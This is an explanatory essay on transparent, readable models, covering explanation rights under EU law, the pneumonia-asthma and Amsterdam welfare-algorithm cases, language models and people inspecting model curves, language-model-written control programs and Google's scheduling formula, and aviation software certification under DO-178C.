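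Reading a model can also show that it relies on something the law forbids. One rule CLIPPER learned from the income data predicts high earnings for people who are married, are at least 30, have a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. A lender that used this rule to assess applicants would be favouring married people, and the act prohibits discrimination by marital status. A compliance officer could spot this in seconds, but the rule would still do well on an accuracy test. Deleting the marital status column would help with a black box too, but the black box might then use other columns, such as joint accounts, as a proxy for marriage. A person reading rules has some chance of noticing such a proxy.

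European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough.

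So publishing a program isn't enough to meet this duty, even if an expert could read all of it. The court also suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company can work this out for a black box by changing the inputs and running it again, which weakens the legal case for transparent models. But it will only learn the effects of the changes it tries. With the two illustrative rules for loan defaults, the lender can give a complete answer, which is that the applicant would have got the loan if they had matched neither rule.

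The ruling also deals with trade secrets, which kept outsiders from settling the argument over COMPAS. A company that wants to protect its method must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A lender that publishes its rules avoids that dispute, but its competitors can copy them.

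## What inspection has found, and what it has missed

Publishing a model's rules protects people only if a reader notices what is wrong with them. The best-known example of a reader catching such an error comes from the mid-1990s study behind Caruana's warning about pneumonia patients with asthma.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

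They also tried a rule learner, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. Caruana, who worked on the study, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule about asthma appeared one night and surprised the team. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, because asthmatics usually got intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

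A model that learns such a rule scores better on accuracy tests because it predicts the recorded deaths better, even though following the rule would send asthmatics home. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model would suit a health insurer, which needs to know who will die under existing care.

Nobody found the asthma pattern in the neural networks. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing the asthma column and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing a single weight.

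In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It was a GAM with one curve for each of 46 inputs, plus 10 heat maps that each showed the joint effect of two inputs. These are the results on 4,352 held-out patients:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.846 |
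| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with 10 pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

On these records, the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the new GAM roughly matched them. Researchers no longer had to give up accuracy to get a model they could read.

The GAM had learned the asthma pattern as well. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a history of asthma cuts the odds of death in these records by 20%. For an otherwise average patient, that lowers the predicted risk from 10.9% to 8.9%. Reading the curves also revealed two similar patterns that the 1990s researchers had missed. A history of chest pain cuts the odds by more than 30%, and chronic lung disease by 18%. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but they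 want someone to investigate before changing the model.

An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But a doctor has to estimate the right value, because the records contain few asthmatics who went without prompt care. The repaired model will probably score slightly worse on held-out records. Having a large model write the rules wouldn't avoid the problem. The model could probably write a rule that asthma raises the risk, but a system like CLIPPER would discard that rule because it would fit the training data badly.

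Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. They could not read them all, so they examined the six that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. A pattern like the one for asthma could easily have been among the terms they did not examine.

### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result passes a round number. If the treatment works, patients just past that threshold may do better than patients just short of it, and a GAM's curve will have a jump or a dip there. Lengerich and colleagues wrote software to look for these shapes. It tests a possible jump by replacing it with a straight line between the neighbouring points and measuring how much worse the curve then fits the recorded deaths. It also looks for curves that rise and then fall.

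One example is creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Without treatment, more creatinine should mean more risk. But in recent intensive-care records from one hospital, risk was highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. Dialysis apparently lowered the risk for patients with the highest levels, so some patients with moderate levels might benefit from it too.

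The hospital's records cover three decades, and some of these effects faded as care improved. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, but the jump at 80 remained. In all three sets of records, patients with extremely high sodium were less likely to die than patients with moderately high sodium. A hospital that used such a model to set priorities could take treatment away from the people who needed it most.

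The curves are more useful for finding unexpected patterns than for explaining them. In the pneumonia data, for example, risk rises sharply when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. This is puzzling if doctors step up treatment at 80, because treatment should lower the risk. Lengerich and colleagues caution that some jumps may come from having too few patients in a range, and that confirming the causes would require following new patients.

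A reader can find a jump only if the model can represent one. Logistic regression on the raw creatinine level fits a straight line, so it would average out the peak, and a reader who checked its single weight for creatinine would see nothing wrong.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a readable model to decide which welfare applications to investigate, but its curves did not show its most serious fault. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements or visit their home, so a wrong flag can do real harm. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, Smart Check, as an explainable boosting machine, which is a GAM whose curves are built from boosted trees. It used 15 inputs, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) mentions previous benefit claims,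 total assets and the number of addresses on file among them. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

Some of this resulted from people reading the list of inputs, which they could also have done with a black-box model. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project, and the city responded by using fewer inputs and dropping age.

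The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then scored about a year of real applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the ones it flagged. These were the results by citizenship:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
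| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model generally can't treat them equally by all of these measures at once. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as people with Western ones.

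To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. For cases that had not deserved investigation, the city did the opposite. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often.

The city then used it on nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot that ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city stopped the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on development. It went back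 to caseworkers, even though its own tests had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

People who read the model could see which inputs it used and how each one changed an applicant's score. Reporters could make up an applicant and follow the calculation. But the city and Lighthouse Reports found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, and neither published account traces it to a particular input. Nationality wasn't an input, so the model has no curve for it. A reader might suspect that people born abroad have more addresses on file, but would need data on birthplace and addresses to check.

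Reading the model would have helped even less in predicting the results of the pilot. The retrained model looked fair on the earlier applications and unfair on the new ones, although its curves were presumably the same. It also flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. That threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Someone reading the model could see the threshold but would need the 7% figure to recognize the problem.

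### Language models as readers

If a model has thousands of curves, people could have a language model check them. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, converted each curve to a list of intervals and values and gave GPT-4 one curve at a time. The whole pneumonia model was too long for the version of GPT-4 they used, but even its longest curve fitted easily. They tested basic reading skills on 31 curves from several models:

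| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read off a value | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, though most of those 9 came close. To check that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating its training data, the researchers swapped the values for men and women in a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. GPT-4 described the altered model correctly and called it counterintuitive.

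Finding faults is harder, because it also requires knowing what the curve should look like. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the most surprising curves in the pneumonia model. GPT-4 included creatinine and suggested that patients with the highest levels might be getting more aggressive care, an answer a clinician rated as accurate and potentially useful. But it left asthma off its list of six inputs, even though its training data may have included papers on the asthma pattern. It did list blood pressure, because risk falls as blood pressure rises. This is probably a false alarm, since low blood pressure is a danger sign in severe infections.

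The researchers seem to have missed a mistake in another of GPT-4's answers. They asked for the average risk of death for an 82-year-old. GPT-4 read the correct value from the age curve, 0.29, converted it from log-odds to a probability and answered 57.2%, which the researchers call correct. But 0.29 is only the amount that age adds to a baseline of about −2.1. The total is about −1.8, a risk of roughly 14%. Only 11% of all the patients died, so 57% for a typical 82-year-old should have looked wrong.

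Neither paper measures what share of known faults GPT-4 finds, or how often it raises false alarms. Both describe their experiments as preliminary, and current language models would probably make fewer mistakes in reading the curves. Before relying on a language model to check another model, an organisation could plant faults and count how many the language model catches.

### People as readers

Researchers have run tests like this on people, with discouraging results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 members of the public estimate the prices of New York apartments, most with help from a model. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, but only some saw the formula behind them. One version of the formula used two inputs and another used eight, but both added $350,000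 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers measured how far people's estimates for this apartment differed from the model's.

| Experiment | People | Setup | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected it less |
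| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected it less without the warning; no clear difference with it |

Where the formula made people worse, the effect was modest, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics). People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output better, so they did understand it, but they were less likely to notice that it was wrong. The researchers think all the numbers distracted people from the strange layout, which would explain why a warning helped.

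The participants were pricing a series of apartments, and nobody had told them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers found the fault by reading the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. So the experiments are a good reason not to give a formula to a busy caseworker, but they are weak evidence against having an auditor read it before anyone uses it. A caseworker might do better with a warning about unusual cases, or by judging each case before seeing the model's estimate.

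Professionals who study a model closely can miss a lot too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset of people's incomes, a model trained on it and charts of how the model worked. Six had a generalized additive model (GAM), and five had boosted trees with charts of SHAP values. The researchers had built in six common problems. They asked the data scientists about each one and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

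| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| 20 misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages had been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns held the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

The data scientists did well on the first two problems, which they could recognise from general experience. The other four were visible in the charts, but the data scientists succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts at them. The researchers had put the false ages only in the records of high earners, which produced a large spike at 38. One participant with a GAM noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their understanding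 of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but wasn't significantly less willing to deploy it. Of all respondents, about two-thirds leaned towards deployment. People shown GAM charts read them more accurately than people shown SHAP charts did, and were more sceptical of the model when the labels were scrambled.

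### Which faults a reader can see

A reader can find a fault if it is written into the model and conflicts with something the reader knows. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous, so they questioned a rule that treated it as lowering risk. Readers can also notice an implausible weight ($350,000 for a bathroom), a threshold where risk suddenly changes, or an input that is obviously a proxy (the curly quotation marks that LeaPR used to detect AI-written text). But someone who reads every line of readable code can still miss a fault, whether it was hidden by accident or on purpose.

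Missing variables are much harder to notice. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data did not include the treatment each patient received, so the doctors had to work out from experience that treatment explained the asthma pattern. Amsterdam had to use data on nationality, which was not in the model, to find the bias in Smart Check.

A model's weights and curves also don't show that an interaction between two inputs is missing. The apartment formula had no term for the number of bathrooms per bedroom, yet each of its weights could look reasonable to someone thinking of ordinary apartments. In the pneumonia data, cancer raises the risk most for the youngest patients. A GAM without pairs of inputs would add the same amount for cancer at every age, so it would underestimate the danger to a 20-year-old with cancer, even though its curves for age and cancer would both look sensible. Caruana and colleagues'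 model did include this pair, but it included only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

Someone reading a model also cannot see whether conditions have changed since it was trained. Amsterdam learned that they had changed only by counting the cases its pilot wrongly flagged. Any organisation that uses a model, readable or not, has to keep checking its results in the same way.

Reading can improve those checks by suggesting cases to try. The researchers had to invent the apartment with three bathrooms because no real one in their data led both formulas to the same bad prediction. Testing the formulas on past sales might never have exposed the fault, but someone who had read the weight for bathrooms would know to try such an apartment.

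## Control policies for machines and infrastructure

A control policy is the function that maps a machine's sensor readings to its next action. A simple thermostat's policy, for example, is to turn the heating on when the room is below 19 degrees. Narrow policies like this are often easy to write as code because they have few inputs, and the inputs already have names, such as temperature or speed. Engineers usually know the physics well enough to build a simulator, which can score thousands of candidate programs without damaging real equipment. Rough rules also work better here than in most tasks, because a controller that pushes slightly too hard can correct itself when it gets a new reading a few milliseconds later.

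Large models are usually too slow to control a machine directly. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model took 1.29 seconds to choose each move in an Atari game, while a program the same model wrote took about 11 millionths of a second. The main alternative to a program is therefore a neural policy, a small network that learns by trying actions in a simulator and adjusting to the rewards (reinforcement learning).

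### A program that balances a pendulum

Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, gave an early demonstration. A motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, but it has only a sixth of the torque needed to lift the pendulum from horizontal. It has to rock the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. A language model wrote about 10,000 candidate programs, and the best ones went into later prompts as examples to improve on. This is the winner, with clearer variable names:

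```
lean  = arctan2(-obs[1], obs[0])     # angle from upright, sign reversed
speed = obs[2]
if abs(lean) < 0.5:                  # within about 29 degrees of upright
    action = 5 * lean - 0.9 * speed
else:
    action = sign(speed)
```

Away from the top, the motor pushes at full power in the direction the pendulum is already moving, to build up its swing. Near the top, the motor pushes against both the pendulum's lean and its motion.

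A reader can first check the program's output against the motor's limits. The motor accepts values between −1 and 1, but the program outputs 2 for a motionless pendulum with a lean of 0.4. The program relies on something else to bring this value within range, and the reader should check that something does. The motor also never starts if the pendulum hangs perfectly still, because its speed is 0 and the sign of 0 is 0. Tests that start from random angles would miss this.

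Sensor failures are just as easy to trace. If the speed sensor sticks at zero, the motor stays off until the pendulum is near the top. If the angle sensor returns "not a number", the test on the third line is false, so the motor pushes even a balanced pendulum at full power in whichever direction it is drifting. An engineer can fix this by adding one line that switches the motor off when a reading is invalid.

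The reader can also check whether the push is strong enough. For a small lean, gravity's pull is roughly the lean times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The motor's push is 5 times the lean times a sixth of that torque, or about 83% of gravity's pull. By these numbers the pendulum should slowly topple. It stayed up in the simulator, so the motor was probably a little stronger than a sixth of that torque, but the margin is thin. The minus sign on the first line also matters. Bosio and Mueller leave it out when they restate the program as a formula, and by their equation of motion that formula would push the pendulum over.

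Their second task was to catch a ball on a string in a cup. The program contained several tests for positions that the cup could never reach. Bosio and Mueller watched it run, noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup, and added two lines that lower the cup when the ball is above it. The edited program failed much less often over 10,000 trials.

### Tuning the numbers separately

Language models are better at choosing the structure of a controller than its numbers. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses software to replace every number in a candidate program with an adjustable parameter and search for better values. For the pendulum, the search changed the 5 to 9.4, which makes the push about one and a half times as strong as gravity's pull.

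The method matters more for complicated machines. On a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, tuning raised the score from 34 to 153. The higher score corresponds to walking backwards at about 1.5 metres per second. All five published programs have fewer than 35 lines.

Short programs can still mislead a casual reader. The program for another four-legged robot appears to have a stability mode, a "balanced stance" mode and a default mode. It enters the stability mode whenever a measure of the robot's uprightness is below 1.131. In this simulator the measure never exceeds 1, so the other two modes never run. The program repeats one fixed set of 12 joint commands, reverses and enlarges them when a single sensor reading is high or low enough, and adds some random noise. A reader who trusted the comments in the code would believe that the robot adjusts its balance, but one who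 knew the range of each sensor could work out in a few minutes what it really does.

### Scores against neural policies

Several papers have compared programs with policies trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the same game with a different scoring formula, and also a driving game. *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a humanoid robot.

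| Task and measure | Program | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, average reward (Guo) | 143.6 | 214 |
| Lunar Lander, runs scoring at least 200 (Guo) | 70% | 60% |
| Lunar Lander, score on new landings (Hu) | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Car Racing, score on new tracks (Hu) | 96.4 | 94.5 |
| Simulated humanoid pushes a box to a target (Choi) | 89% | 2% |
| Simulated humanoid lifts a box (Choi) | 76% | 0% |

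Guo and colleagues' 59-line program succeeds more often than PPO, which they regard as a sign of reliability. But the average scores suggest that its failures are worse. If successful runs score about 250 with either controller, PPO's failed runs must average about 160, which suggests clumsy landings, and the program's must average about −105, which suggests crashes. The 10-percentage-point difference in success rate could also be luck, since Guo and colleagues scored programs on only 10 runs each.

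The published excerpt of the program shows one way the craft could crash. When the craft is high above the ground, the program first checks whether it is falling too fast and, if so, fires the main engine. The program checks the tilt only if the speed is acceptable. A craft falling fast on its side would therefore fire its engine sideways, unless a case omitted from the excerpt prevents this.

The programs far outperformed PPO on the humanoid tasks, but PPO is a weak baseline there. Choi and colleagues also compared their programs with a method that learns each task from a human demonstration. Both methods got through a door essentially every time, but the demonstration method carried and placed a box successfully in 98% of trials, compared with 81% for the programs. Each program was the best of 10 attempts, which cost about $11 per task. A single attempt succeeded only 44% of the time on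 average across the tasks and the two walking controllers tested.

Ahmed and colleagues' programs beat PPO, trained for 20 million steps, on three of six Atari games and lost to it on the other three, including Pong. The changes that improved the programs are easy to follow, though. One Pong program scored −8 because it moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to the ball's predicted position five steps later, which raised the score to +18.

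They also tested the programs under changed physics. Programs for Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, still worked with stronger gravity and narrower gaps. Retuning the programs' numbers fixed some of the remaining failures, but reversed gravity required a new program. A useless controller can also score highly. Their simulated humanoid scored 473, mostly from a reward for not falling over, and ended up 44 centimetres behind where it started.

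Evidence from infrastructure is thinner. In *EvolveSignal* (2025), a program for timing traffic lights cut delays by 20% and stops by 47% at one congested junction, compared with Webster's method, a standard formula for fixed signal timings. A trained neural policy would be much harder to beat. *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization* (2026) applies the same approach to charging electric cars at home, using a simulator and data from real Australian households.

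### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

The best evidence from real use comes from a formula that helps assign computing jobs across Google's data centres. A system called Borg places each job on a machine with enough free processors and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors, which engineers call stranded.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a coding agent in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and software scores each version. An early version of the agent started from Google's existing scheduling rule and produced this one, shown here with simpler names:

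```
cpu = job.cpu / machine.free_cpu
mem = job.mem / machine.free_mem
score = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
```

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Free on the machine | Share of processors used | Share of memory used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
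| 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The last two terms of the formula add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. The second machine scores badly because the job would leave it with plenty of memory but few processors. The first two terms favour emptier machines, so the third machine scores best. An engineer might worry that this leaves too few empty machines for very large jobs, and could test that directly. The engineer would also notice that a job requesting no processors would cause a division by zero.

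Google tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the agent had not used, then rolled it out to every data centre. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

Novikov and colleagues say Google chose the formula over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the learned policy, so nobody outside Google can tell how much better the formula performed. But the result fits the pattern for tasks with few inputs, since the formula needs only four numbers.

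Much of the safety comes from Borg, which first selects the machines that can run a job. The formula only ranks them. A bad formula could waste capacity, but neither it nor a neural network in its place could put a job on a machine that is too small. Readability mainly helps engineers work out why the scheduler made an odd choice and correct it.

### Cameras, contact and traffic

Most of these experiments avoid raw camera images. Ahmed and colleagues used software that turned each Atari frame into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and Choi and colleagues tracked their real robot with a motion-capture system. Hu and colleagues' driving program worked directly from images, using standard image-processing functions. The game shows a plain grey road on green grass from above, so simple colour tests work well there. Such tests would fail on a real street with shadows, snow and parked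 cars, and nobody has written a readable program that recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does.

Handling objects is also difficult because small errors in contact can have large effects, and simulators reproduce contact poorly. In Choi and colleagues' lifting task, the robot's arms often swept against the box and knocked it off its stand. The language model detected the fall but didn't identify the arms' path as the cause. With one of the two walking controllers, a short hint about geometry raised the success rate from 25% to 72%. The box still slipped from the robot's grip because the neural network that moved the robot's joints couldn't maintain enough force.

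A driving program in dense traffic lacks information about what other people will do. A driver who wants to merge has to judge whether the next driver will make room, which depends partly on how the merging driver behaves. That willingness can't be measured by a sensor or predicted from the laws of physics. A simulator would need realistic human drivers to score a merging program properly.

### Readable code around a learned component

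Engineers can use readable code for part of a control system even when another part is a neural network. In a self-driving car, a neural network might find the road and the other vehicles, and a short program might use their positions to steer and brake. Such a system is only partly transparent, because identifying a shape as a pedestrian is often the most critical decision, and the neural network makes it. Hu and colleagues, who propose this design, overstate its transparency when they argue that the critical decision logic stays fully transparent even when perception is a black box.

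Another option is to let a neural policy drive and use a readable safety monitor to overrule it. A simple monitor for a car, with illustrative numbers, could work like this:

```
stopping = 0.5 * speed + speed**2 / (2 * 6)
if gap < stopping + 2:
    brake()
else:
    follow(network_command)
```

The first term is the distance the car covers in half a second before the brakes take hold, and the second is the braking distance at 6 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, the monitor brakes if an obstacle is within about 28 metres. An engineer can see that this assumes good brakes and a dry road. On ice, where braking might reach only 2 metres per second squared, the car would need about 66 metres.

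A reader can confirm from these lines that the car will brake whenever the measured gap is too small, whatever the neural policy outputs. People can therefore rely on that limit without understanding the policy. But if `gap` comes from a network that fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor won't react. Engineers therefore have to test the detector in every condition the car will meet, or measure the gap separately, for example with radar. The monitor also covers only the danger it was written to check, so it could brake correctly for an obstacle and cause a collision with the lorry behind.

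Choi and colleagues instead use a readable program to decide where the robot should walk and reach, and a neural network to turn those commands into joint movements. A reader can check that the program never commands too high a speed, but can't tell whether the robot will keep its balance. One program for pressing a button succeeded in 90% of simulated trials but only 20% of real ones. The robot's hand stopped a few centimetres short, although nothing in the code was obviously wrong. Using observations from the real trials, the language model changed the program to move the target inwards and press for longer, and the success rate returned to 90%.

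## What certification of safety-critical software requires

Developers of software that flies an airliner have to satisfy a regulator before it can be used. Supporters of transparent programs often say that regulators demand logic they can inspect. Aviation is a good test of that claim because its software rules are among the strictest and its regulators have spent years deciding what to do about neural networks.

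The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA approved in 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes it as ED-12C. The US regulator, the FAA, describes it as an acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, but not the only way. A company that chooses DO-178C should meet every objective for its software's level, according to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*. The level depends on the harm that a failure could do:

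| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition in each decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
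| D | Minor, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |

### From requirement to code and back

At level A, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then low-level requirements that are detailed enough to code from.
2. They link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every line of code back to a requirement. If a line has no requirement behind it, they have to remove it or explain it.
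3. They write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs.
4. They run the tests and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If a part never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.
5. They check any machine instructions that the compiler added and that match no line of the source code.

Step 4 is needed because tests written from requirements can't reveal a function that nobody asked for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which NASA published for the previous version of the standard, gives the example of software that monitors a traffic light. One programmer might write it to report red when the red lamp is on, and another to report red when the green and yellow lamps are both off. The two programs give the same result until a bulb fails, when the second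 reports red even though the red lamp is off. A tester who has only the requirement can't know which version's faults to test for.

These steps do not require any one person to understand the whole program, but step 2 works only if people can tell what each line is for. DO-178C therefore assumes readable code more than it requires it. Slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a planned standard for learned software, say that one assumption behind the current rules is that people design software for other people to understand and audit.

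### One decision with three conditions

The measure for level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false check, and a decision is the whole expression that combines them. The tests have to show that each condition can change the decision's result by itself.

Take an airliner's ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to destroy lift. In this simplified version, they should extend when the thrust levers are at idle and either the landing gear carries weight or the wheels are spinning:

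```
extend = idle and (weight or spinning)
```

Four tests are enough:

| Test | Idle | Weight | Spinning | Extend | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | Wheels skidding on a flooded runway |
| 2 | false | true | false | false | About to start the take-off run |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | Gliding towards the runway |
| 4 | true | false | true | true | Wheels have touched, but the wings still carry the weight |

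Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the thrust levers but have different outcomes, so the levers affect the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for weight, and tests 3 and 4 show it for spinning.

Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but a decision with n conditions has up to 2ⁿ combinations. MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of about 20,000 decisions in the software of five level A systems from 1995. About 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying all the combinations of 36 conditions would take 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

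The saving has a price. Suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets, as in the moderator's rule that removed any post with a report:

```
extend = idle and weight or spinning
```

In a language such as C or Python, the spoilers now extend whenever the wheels are spinning, which includes every take-off run. All four tests still give the expected results and achieve full MC/DC. A different second test, with only the wheels spinning, would have exposed the error and covered the correct decision just as well. The standard calls for tests based on requirements for this reason, since a written requirement that the spoilers stay shut during take-off would have led to a test of that case.

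Coverage is better at finding code that can never run. For example, it would have flagged two of the three modes in the simulated four-legged robot's program, because no test could trigger them.

### Full coverage from a single test

The code that runs a simple neural network is short:

```
for layer in network:
    for neuron in layer:
        total = neuron.bias + weighted_sum(neuron.weights, inputs)
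        neuron.output = total if total > 0 else 0
    inputs = outputs_of(layer)
```

One test input runs every line of a neural network's code. The only decision that depends on the input is whether a neuron's total is above zero, and it has a single condition. In a network with hundreds of neurons, some totals will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so one input is enough for full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

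The coverage rule is meant to reveal unwanted functions. A coverage test on a neural network meets the rule as written but can't reveal them. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers can't link a particular weight to a particular requirement. The network would get the same score if its weights steered the aircraft into a mountain. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* makes this point about coverage measures in general. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote it, work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, so they have an interest in getting networks approved.

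A readable rule set does much better on this measure, because each rule is a separate piece of code that testers must trigger and explain. The advantage shrinks for transparent models that keep their logic in data. For example, a short loop that looks up phrases in a dictionary of 200,000 weights would also reach full coverage after a few tests.

### Cars and industrial systems

ISO 26262, for road vehicles, and IEC 61508, for industrial systems, list techniques and say how strongly they recommend each one at each risk level. The levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D in ISO 26262 and from SIL 1 to SIL 4 in IEC 61508. Both standards recommend MC/DC at the lower levels and highly recommend it at the top level, so they give developers more choice than DO-178C does.

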